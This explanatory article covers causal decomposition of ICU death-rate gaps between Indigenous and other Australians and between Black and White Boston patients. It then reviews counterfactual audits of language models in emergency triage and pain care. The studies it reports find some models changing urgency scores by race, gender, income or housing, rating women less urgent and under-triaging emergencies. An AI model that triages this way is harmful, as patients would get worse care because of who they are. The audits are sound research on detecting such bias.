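
The totals have opposite signs, but each component has the same sign in both countries. The totals differ mainly because the harm from worse health was twice as large in Australia. Someone who saw only the Australian gap of 0.4 points would miss an effect almost seven times that size. Small totals are common, and *Incidence and outcomes of critical illness in Indigenous peoples*, a systematic review, pooled eight studies and found no clear difference in intensive care deaths between Indigenous and other patients.

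Most of the spurious effect comes from age. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and Black patients in Boston were 6.3 years younger than White ones. The indirect effect comes from minority patients' worse chronic health, more frequent unplanned admissions, and higher share of admissions for medical reasons rather than surgery (69% for Indigenous patients compared with 45% for other Australian patients). Medical admissions carry a higher risk of death than surgical ones.

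A path that favours minority patients can still reflect disadvantage. Plečko and colleagues think Indigenous patients are younger because chronic illness and poor access to care bring them to intensive care earlier in life. They warn that the sign of an effect doesn't show whether a group suffers discrimination.

The split between the spurious and indirect paths also depends on how researchers classify each variable. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder, but position in adulthood may result from race. The Australian postcodes describe where adults live. If researchers classified socioeconomic status as a mediator instead, the indirect harm would probably rise above 2.7 points, and the spurious advantage would grow by the same amount. The direct effect would not change, because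 it compares patients who are alike on both the confounders and the mediators.

### Why minority patients seem protected

The direct effect is surprising because, among patients with the same recorded age, diagnosis and severity, those from the minority died less often. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains this, because it appeared among medical admissions but not surgical ones, and in two very distantly related populations. Unrecorded poverty is also an unlikely cause, since it would normally raise minority patients' risk.

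The group's lower death rate may be due to selection, meaning differences in who reaches intensive care. When people have poor access to primary care, conditions that a family doctor could have controlled become emergencies. Intensive care units then admit more of these patients, who are less ill than their records suggest, and this lowers the group's death rate.

Suppose that 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B catch the same infection. In each group, 100 people have a severe form. All of them need intensive care, and 40% of them die there. The rest have a milder form, which kills 5% of those who need intensive care. Family doctors treat most of group A's mild cases early, so only 100 of them reach intensive care, compared with 300 in group B. If the records don't distinguish the two forms, they show 45 deaths among 200 patients in group A (22.5%) and 55 among 400 in group B (13.8%).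 Being in group B therefore appears to protect patients, even though more people in that group died.

To test this idea, the researchers compared the Australian admissions with census figures. Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians of the same age to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age band and type of admission, the apparent protection tended to be larger where Indigenous people's excess risk of admission was larger (correlation 0.45, uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.68). Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care, which suggests poor care outside hospital.

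This evidence supports the explanation but does not establish it. Admission rates also depend on how common each disease is, which the researchers did not measure, and they could calculate these rates only for Australia. The severity score might also overstate how ill some patients are. In an earlier study of the same registry, 8.2% of Indigenous patients were on long-term dialysis, compared with 2.9% of others. If the score counts a stable dialysis patient's abnormal blood results as acute illness, the patient will do better than predicted.

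*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that methods for measuring effects along separate paths generally fail when entry into the data depends on both the sensitive characteristic and other variables. In its example, a dataset of law school applicants, the usual models assume that the men who applied would, on average, resemble the women who applied if they had been born female, but some of these men might then never have applied.

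If Indigenous status and unrecorded severity of illness both affect who is admitted to intensive care, the two become related among admitted patients even if they are unrelated in the population. This breaks the assumption that no unrecorded factor links the group with death. If Plečko and colleagues' explanation is right, the 0.5 points reflect who was admitted, not a protective effect of being Indigenous.

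The direction of the Australian effect is also in doubt. Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people*, analysed 330,712 admissions from the same registry between 2017 and 2019. With adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity and socioeconomic status, Indigenous patients had 1.11 times the odds of dying in hospital (margin of error 1.01 to 1.22). For a patient at average risk, that raises the risk of death by about 0.8 percentage points, whereas Plečko and colleagues found a decrease of 0.5 points.

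The two studies differ in the years they cover, how they adjust for severity and which admissions they include. Secombe and colleagues kept only each patient's first admission. If the later study counted repeat admissions separately, each earlier stay of a returning patient would count as a survival. That would lower the death rate most in the group with more readmissions, here the Indigenous patients.

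### Survival over six months

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) extended the method from deaths in hospital to survival over time. For each day after admission, the formula replaces the death rate with the chance of surviving beyond that day. Patients whose follow-up ended when the registry extracted its data count only up to that date. The method assumes that this cut-off is unrelated to their risk of dying, which is reasonable for an administrative date.

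The study covered 249,958 Australian admissions between January 2023 and July 2024. Non-Indigenous patients' survival advantage grew over the first three weeks and then shrank, and after 80 days it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The components of the gap did not shrink, so a hospital that tracked only the total would have wrongly concluded that the inequality had disappeared. By day 50, the indirect path had reduced Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 points, and this loss kept growing until day 180. The advantage from their younger age also grew, while the direct advantage levelled off after about 50 days.

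Secombe and colleagues followed patients for a year and also found almost no overall gap. But after adjustment, Indigenous patients' risk of death was 1.20 times that of other patients, so the two studies again disagree about the direct path. The ratio rose to 1.45 when they counted as Indigenous anyone described that way in either the hospital registry or the national death register. This rise is poor evidence of a larger gap, because the death register describes only people who have died, so the broader definition could add deaths to the Indigenous group but not long-term survivors.

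### Who decides which paths are legitimate

The decomposition gives the size of each path but can't show which ones are unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14% higher than women's. Gender might have affected decisions directly, which would be plainly wrong. It might also have affected which departments people applied to, and many would accept a gap that arose because departments differ in the share of applicants they admit.

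American law makes a similar distinction. The doctrine of disparate treatment forbids using the characteristic itself, which corresponds roughly to the direct path. Disparate impact also covers the other paths, but allows a practice that serves a genuine need of the organisation. Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to lawyers, policymakers and experts in the field to judge whether a practice meets that test.

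The choice of which causal paths are legitimate also determines which fairness measure makes sense. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, place two measures at opposite ends of a scale. A model should give both groups the same average prediction if no path is legitimate, but calibration within groups is enough if all paths are.

In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, Jackson (2019) asks which covariates are "allowable", meaning that differences in them are a fair reason for different outcomes. Which intensive care figure matters depends on which covariates are considered allowable.

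| Question about death rates | Paths included | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they differ between the groups? | All | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Do they differ at the same age and sex? | Indirect and direct | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| Do they differ among equally ill patients? | Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |

A health ministry would probably ask the second question, and someone inspecting an intensive care unit would ask the third. Jackson gives reasons for each choice. It makes sense to adjust for age because ignoring it can hide unjust differences when minority patients are younger. The case for adjusting for earlier illness is less clear. A clinic can't undo an earlier illness but can manage it well, so differences that result from it may still be unfair. But if a regulator ranks clinics without adjusting for it, clinics may avoid patients with complicated conditions.

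Jackson does not consider socioeconomic status a fair reason for a difference in medical treatment. By that standard, the Australian figure of −2.2 points is probably too small, because the calculation also gives both groups the same socioeconomic status.

### Splitting a model's predictions

In *Mind the gap* (2024, not the study of anaesthetists' ratings with the same title), Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to predictions. They prove that, if the diagram is right, the best possible predicted risk has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome. The best possible model of the Australian deaths would therefore predict a risk 0.4 points higher for Indigenous patients, made up of the same 1.8, −2.7 and 0.5.

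An auditor can split the gap in recorded outcomes and the gap in predictions into causal paths, then compare the two path by path. If they differ on a path, the model has introduced that difference. When the researchers tried this on the data for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, race had no significant direct effect on reoffending but a significant direct effect on the score. As with the earlier methods, the comparison would mislead the auditor if the recorded outcomes were wrong.

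Race has no direct effect on the predictions of a model without a race field if the causal diagram includes all the model's inputs, because patients with the same record get the same prediction. If an Australian model had no proxies for Indigenous status, it would learn mostly from the 96% of patients who are not Indigenous. It would then predict a death rate of about 8.4% for Indigenous patients, compared with their actual rate of 7.9%.

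If it did use a surrogate, the result would depend on whether the auditor treated that variable as a mediator. In the earlier example, a model flagged group A 24 points more often because of an irrelevant billing code. If the auditor includes the code among the mediators, the whole gap counts as indirect, and someone may accept it as legitimate; otherwise, the gap counts as direct. As with matching, someone has to decide which variables are medically relevant, whereas in risk-adjusted regression that choice is based on the data.

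A threshold can also enlarge a difference, as it did for the model that knew only patients' sex and flagged every man and no woman. In Plečko and Bareinboim's version, a company has hired 49% of women and 51% of men, and a threshold of 50% turns this 2-point difference into 100 points. The researchers call the part of a gap that comes from the threshold the margin complement. For one person it is

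M = (1 if the score reaches the threshold, otherwise 0) − score

They tried this on a hypothetical triage system for the Boston hospital, which gives the closest monitoring to the half of patients most likely to die or to stay more than ten days. The direct path made Black patients less likely to get this monitoring, and the threshold increased the effect, mostly through a small number of patients. The other two paths made them more likely to get it. If selection explains the direct effect, the lower risk predicted for Black patients is accurate for those who now reach the unit. But a hospital that used race to give them less monitoring would be penalising them for a shortage of care elsewhere.

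Plečko and Bareinboim want regulators to say whether a legitimate difference in risk may grow when a threshold turns it into decisions. Forbidding any increase would work badly for many treatments. Suppose a drug does more good than harm only when a patient's risk is above 10%, and everyone in group A has a 9% risk and everyone in group B an 11% risk. To keep the difference in treatment rates at 2 percentage points, doctors could treat 9% of group A and 11% of group B. The drug would do the treated patients in group A more harm than good, and the other 89% of group B would go without a drug that would help them. The rule makes more sense when places are scarce, because a patient just below the cut-off needs help almost as much as one just above it.

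### Can race be a cause?

The decomposition requires asking what would happen to a patient if they belonged to a different group. Some statisticians think this question has no answer. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) summarises their view that only something a person undergoes, such as a treatment, can be a cause, so an attribute can't. Researchers can't assign people a race as they would assign a drug in a trial. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), VanderWeele and Robinson proposed asking instead about things people can change, such as education or income.

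A deeper objection starts from the view that race is a social category. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers sent employers job applications under Black-sounding or White-sounding names. Applications with White-sounding names received 50% more replies. Critics such as Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu argue that names, schools and neighbourhoods are part of what race is, so it makes no sense to change a person's race while holding these fixed. In the intensive care study, the same objection applies to comparing an Indigenous patient with a non-Indigenous one who has the same illnesses and lives in an equally poor area. If poverty and poor access to care are part of what being Indigenous means in Australia, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

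One reply is that other people's perception of race can be a cause. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) treats changing the names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, the way others perceive it. This works for decisions, where researchers can, for instance, show doctors the same invented patient described as Black or as White. It works less well for deaths, because perception can affect a patient's treatment in intensive care but not the chronic illness the patient arrived with.

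Mossé and colleagues defend a broader claim, treating race as a general description of many specific social and natural features, much as red is a general description of crimson. If a bird pecks at anything red, it pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red, and the two causes don't compete. On this view, changing someone's race means changing some of the specific features, and researchers have to state which ones. This answers the objection that the question makes no sense. It doesn't settle which features to include, but it makes the choice explicit, so others can dispute it.

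Readers can also use the numbers without the causal claim. R(1, 0, 0) is an average of non-Indigenous patients' death rates, weighted to match Indigenous patients' records. This calculation describes the two groups correctly even if race causes nothing, but without the causal claim it doesn't predict the effect of any change.

Jackson's method makes such predictions without treating race as something to change. In an example about high blood pressure, the goal is to estimate how much the racial gap in blood pressure control would shrink if doctors increased Black patients' treatment as often as that of White patients with the same age, sex, diabetes status and blood pressure. A similar analysis for Australia would estimate how many intensive care admissions and deaths Indigenous people would avoid if they saw a family doctor as often as other people with the same health needs. It would require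 data on visits to family doctors, which the intensive care analysis did not include.

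## Emergency triage by language models: changing one fact about the patient

The intensive care study had to estimate how patients would have fared as members of another group. Language models learn from large amounts of text and answer written prompts, so a tester can examine a similar question directly. The tester describes a patient in writing, changes one detail in a copy and compares the model's two answers.

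Many of these tests use emergency triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently each new arrival needs care. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for stable patients who probably need no tests or treatment.

### A sentence instead of a column

The St Louis researchers made a similar change when they reversed the recorded sex in a table of surgical patients. A model trained on a table accepts only that table's columns, but a language model accepts any sentence. A tester can therefore test the effect of housing, debts or fear of a partner, even if no hospital database has a field for them.

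Text also makes the test harder to interpret. A table records the sex of nearly every patient, but a written description can omit such details, and comparing "Black" with "White" is a different test from comparing "Black" with no mention of race. The same fact can also be worded in many ways, and each wording may suggest something else about the patient. Many language models generate text partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt can vary.

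### Thirty-two details

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 possible proxies for race, poverty or access to care. Some came from earlier research and others from ChatGPT, and Zhang reviewed all of them by hand. The test cases were 220 real emergency visits to a Boston hospital. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini received each patient's age, gender, race, main complaint and vital signs, along with the rules of the index. It scored each visit without the proxy, then with a favourable and an unfavourable version of it. The table paraphrases three of the pairs.

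| Detail | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Has comprehensive private insurance | Is uninsured and has delayed care because of cost |
| Mode of arrival | Came by car after recognising the symptoms promptly | Came by ambulance after delays in finding transport |
| Time of arrival | Came in the daytime, with full staffing | Came at 3 a.m., with fewer staff |

For each detail, Zhang calculated the average change in score with a 95% confidence interval and counted the change as significant if the interval excluded zero. The favourable and unfavourable versions led to significantly different scores for three quarters of the details, or about 24. If none of the details had any effect, chance would produce one or two such results. Zhang shows the size of each change only in charts. An average change of 0.1 could mean that 22 of the 220 patients moved by one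 level.

The changes followed three patterns. For some details, the unfavourable version made the patient seem more urgent and the favourable version less urgent. For others, both versions moved the score in the same direction. The remaining details had little effect. Zhang takes the second pattern as a sign that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. Another explanation is that triage notes rarely mention something without a reason, so even a reassuring sentence can suggest that a topic matters.

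Zhang removed clinical information from the sentences, but some remained. The uninsured patient has also delayed care, and the ambulance patient has waited for transport. Either delay could make an illness worse, so the test can't separate the effect of insurance or transport from the effect of the delay.

### Stated race, income and housing

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income ones. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more often sent for urgent care, invasive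 procedures or mental health evaluations that their condition did not justify. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

These results are less precise than the 1.7 million recommendations suggest, because the recommendations cover only 1,000 cases. More answers about the same cases add little evidence about how the models would treat other patients.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, changed the gender and first name in 9,346 cases built from real emergency records. Five models gave the two versions different scores in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which changed the most scores, disadvantaged men slightly more often than women. DeepSeek's scores were almost equally well calibrated for women and men against hospital admissions, so a test of calibration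 within groups would have missed the difference in its ratings.

In November 2026 the same two researchers tested newer models and found almost no effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave 17 models short pain cases, with the patient described as one of four races and two sexes. Some of the models had been released that autumn, but the strongest ones from the leading companies weren't included. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and one part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity: the share of answers that gave the same White male patient the higher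 opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, also found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to access, according to Epocrates. NDTV reports that the test used 60 invented cases, each under 16 conditions. The service still rated 52% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and descriptions that played down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7.

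### Real and invented cases

The type of case may explain part of the disagreement. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran the same test on 352 real emergency visits by children and on 245 cases in the style of the index's handbook. They added one phrase about the patient at a time and told the models to ignore such information. Phrases about race or language changed 53% of GPT-OSS-120B's scores on the real visits but 26% on the handbook cases. Eight of the nine models changed fewer scores on the handbook cases. A handbook case usually fits one level clearly, but a real patient may fall between two, so a small detail can change the score. Tests on invented cases may therefore understate how much these details affect scores in a hospital.

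An invented case can also make bias impossible to find. In a pilot for their pain study, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 60% to 100% of answers. The researchers removed the ratings before the main tests.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

Suppose a model scores a borderline male patient as level 3 in 90% of its answers and as level 2 in the other 10%. Two answers to the same prompt will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the model gives level 2 in 20% of its answers when the patient is a woman, the man's and the woman's scores will differ 26% of the time. Most of that 26% is noise, and the real effect is a 10-point rise in the chance of the more urgent score. Testers therefore have to repeat unchanged prompts and report how often the answers differ. An average change in score, like Zhang's, is less affected by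 this noise because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

How often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same varies between models and tasks. Gemini-3-Flash changed about 0.4% of its triage scores when the prompt stayed the same, compared with 11.7% when the patient's gender changed. Young and Matthews' pain study cites work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which one clinical model changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% of repeated runs about controlled drugs.

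Irrelevant additions to a prompt can change a model's answer even if the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Aljohani and colleagues tested, gave identical scores in five repeated runs. The table shows how its scores changed when the researchers added a phrase about something the original descriptions had not mentioned.

| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
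|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding "Black" changed 19% of the scores and adding "White" changed 16%, with almost the same balance between more and less urgent scores. Most of this effect seems to come from adding any phrase about race. Testing only "Black" could have made the full 19% look like an effect of the patient's race. The two housing phrases, by contrast, moved scores in opposite directions, and the model rated homeless children as more urgent than children with stable homes.

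### Ambulances as a sign of illness and a surrogate

When every clinical fact is fixed, a change in score can't come from the other differences between patients that made the earlier cases hard to interpret. It must come from the changed detail, its wording or random variation. The change may still be correct, because the detail itself can be evidence of how ill the patient is. For example, paramedics may have brought someone in because they could not walk or breathe properly, and a child who has recently left hospital may be relapsing.

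Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and use "potential bias" only when the detail has no clinical justification. They told the models to ignore race, insurance and housing but left mode of arrival off the list. When they added that an ambulance crew had alerted the hospital, Qwen2.5-7B rated 28% of the children as more urgent, which may be reasonable. A version of the model retrained on triage cases rated 10.5% of children as less urgent when told that they had arrived during a busy night or weekend. This is harder to defend, because a crowded hospital doesn't make a child less ill.

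Ambulance use can also be associated with race. Zhang found that White patients were more likely than Black patients with the same triage score to arrive by ambulance. A model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity will therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent. The comparison relies on nurses' scores, so if nurses underestimate how ill Black patients are, the gap between equally ill patients could be even larger.

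In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with the same symptoms and vital signs, and 100 in each group are seriously ill. Patients in group B use ambulances less, perhaps because of cost.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive by ambulance | 300 | 150 |
| Seriously ill among them | 80 (27%) | 40 (27%) |
| Arrive by car | 700 | 850 |
| Seriously ill among them | 20 (3%) | 60 (7%) |

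Arriving by ambulance indicates the same risk in both groups, so it is a valid warning sign for a model to use. But if the model gives priority only to ambulance patients, it finds 80 of the seriously ill patients in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B. Changing the patient's race in the description would not affect the urgency rating, because the model doesn't use race. Changing "car" to "ambulance" would raise the urgency, which is correct on average. Neither test would show that the model misses 60% of group B's seriously ill patients. Telling the model to ignore how patients arrive would remove this gap but also discard a useful sign, so better clinical information about patients who come by car would help more.

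### Judging which changes are justified

Physicians' advice can serve as a standard for judging a model's. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians and five language models whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit or needed tests. They then changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant. No physician saw two versions of the same case. In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. Restricting the comparison to these cases favours the physicians, but it does identify changes in the models' advice that most doctors would not have made.

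Physicians in the ChatGPT Health test could not say whether 384 of the 960 case versions needed emergency care immediately, according to *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate prompt, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers shows how a model weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. As in the St Louis models, this weighting implies a probability threshold for referral, which is 17% if a missed emergency counts five times as much as an unnecessary referral and 9% if it counts ten times as much.

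Yamin and colleagues' method could help explain a changed score, though they did not compare patient groups. A model might give a 12% probability of an emergency whether or not the patient is homeless, yet refer only the homeless patient because it applies a lower threshold to people with nowhere to recover. A hospital may approve of that lower threshold. If the probability changes, the hospital can check it against homeless patients' actual outcomes.

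Young and Matthews' pain study describes a triage test by Jarrett and colleagues (2026) that used patient outcomes to judge changes in priority. Mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness, age, substance use or frequent visits led to harmful changes, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. But outcomes are an imperfect standard. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) points out that they don't reflect everything the nurse could see at the time. Quick treatment can also make a seriously ill patient look, in hindsight, like someone who could have waited.

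### What one changed word leaves behind

Changing "man" to "woman" has the same weakness as swapping the recorded sex in St Louis, because a drug for an enlarged prostate, for example, would still reveal the original sex. For this reason, Young and Matthews excluded 22 triage cases with conditions specific to one sex, but lists of medicines and complaints can still contain less obvious clues.

Removing details can work better than changing them. When the researchers removed name, age and gender from the triage cases, the share of scores that Gemini-3-Flash changed fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of agreement with nurses. DeepSeek no longer rated women as less urgent more often than it did men. When the researchers put the age back, a ratio of 1.25 to 1 against women returned, which they attribute to age. That explanation is puzzling if the two versions of a case differ only in name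 and gender, because removing both would make them identical even with the age included. The ratio may then reflect chance among the few scores that still changed.

Names also carry information beyond gender and race. In the pain study, one model seemed to rate every minority patient's pain slightly higher than a White man's. The study used two names for each group, and most of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker.

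The tests of race have the same limit. Replacing "Black" with "White" leaves the patient's insurance, neighbourhood and journey to hospital unchanged, so the test measures only the direct effect of the word. The model may still rate Black patients as less urgent on average because of those other details, just as a network can detect race from an X-ray with no race label. A hospital can find out only by running the model on its real patients and comparing the scores of Black and White patients who turned out to be equally ill.
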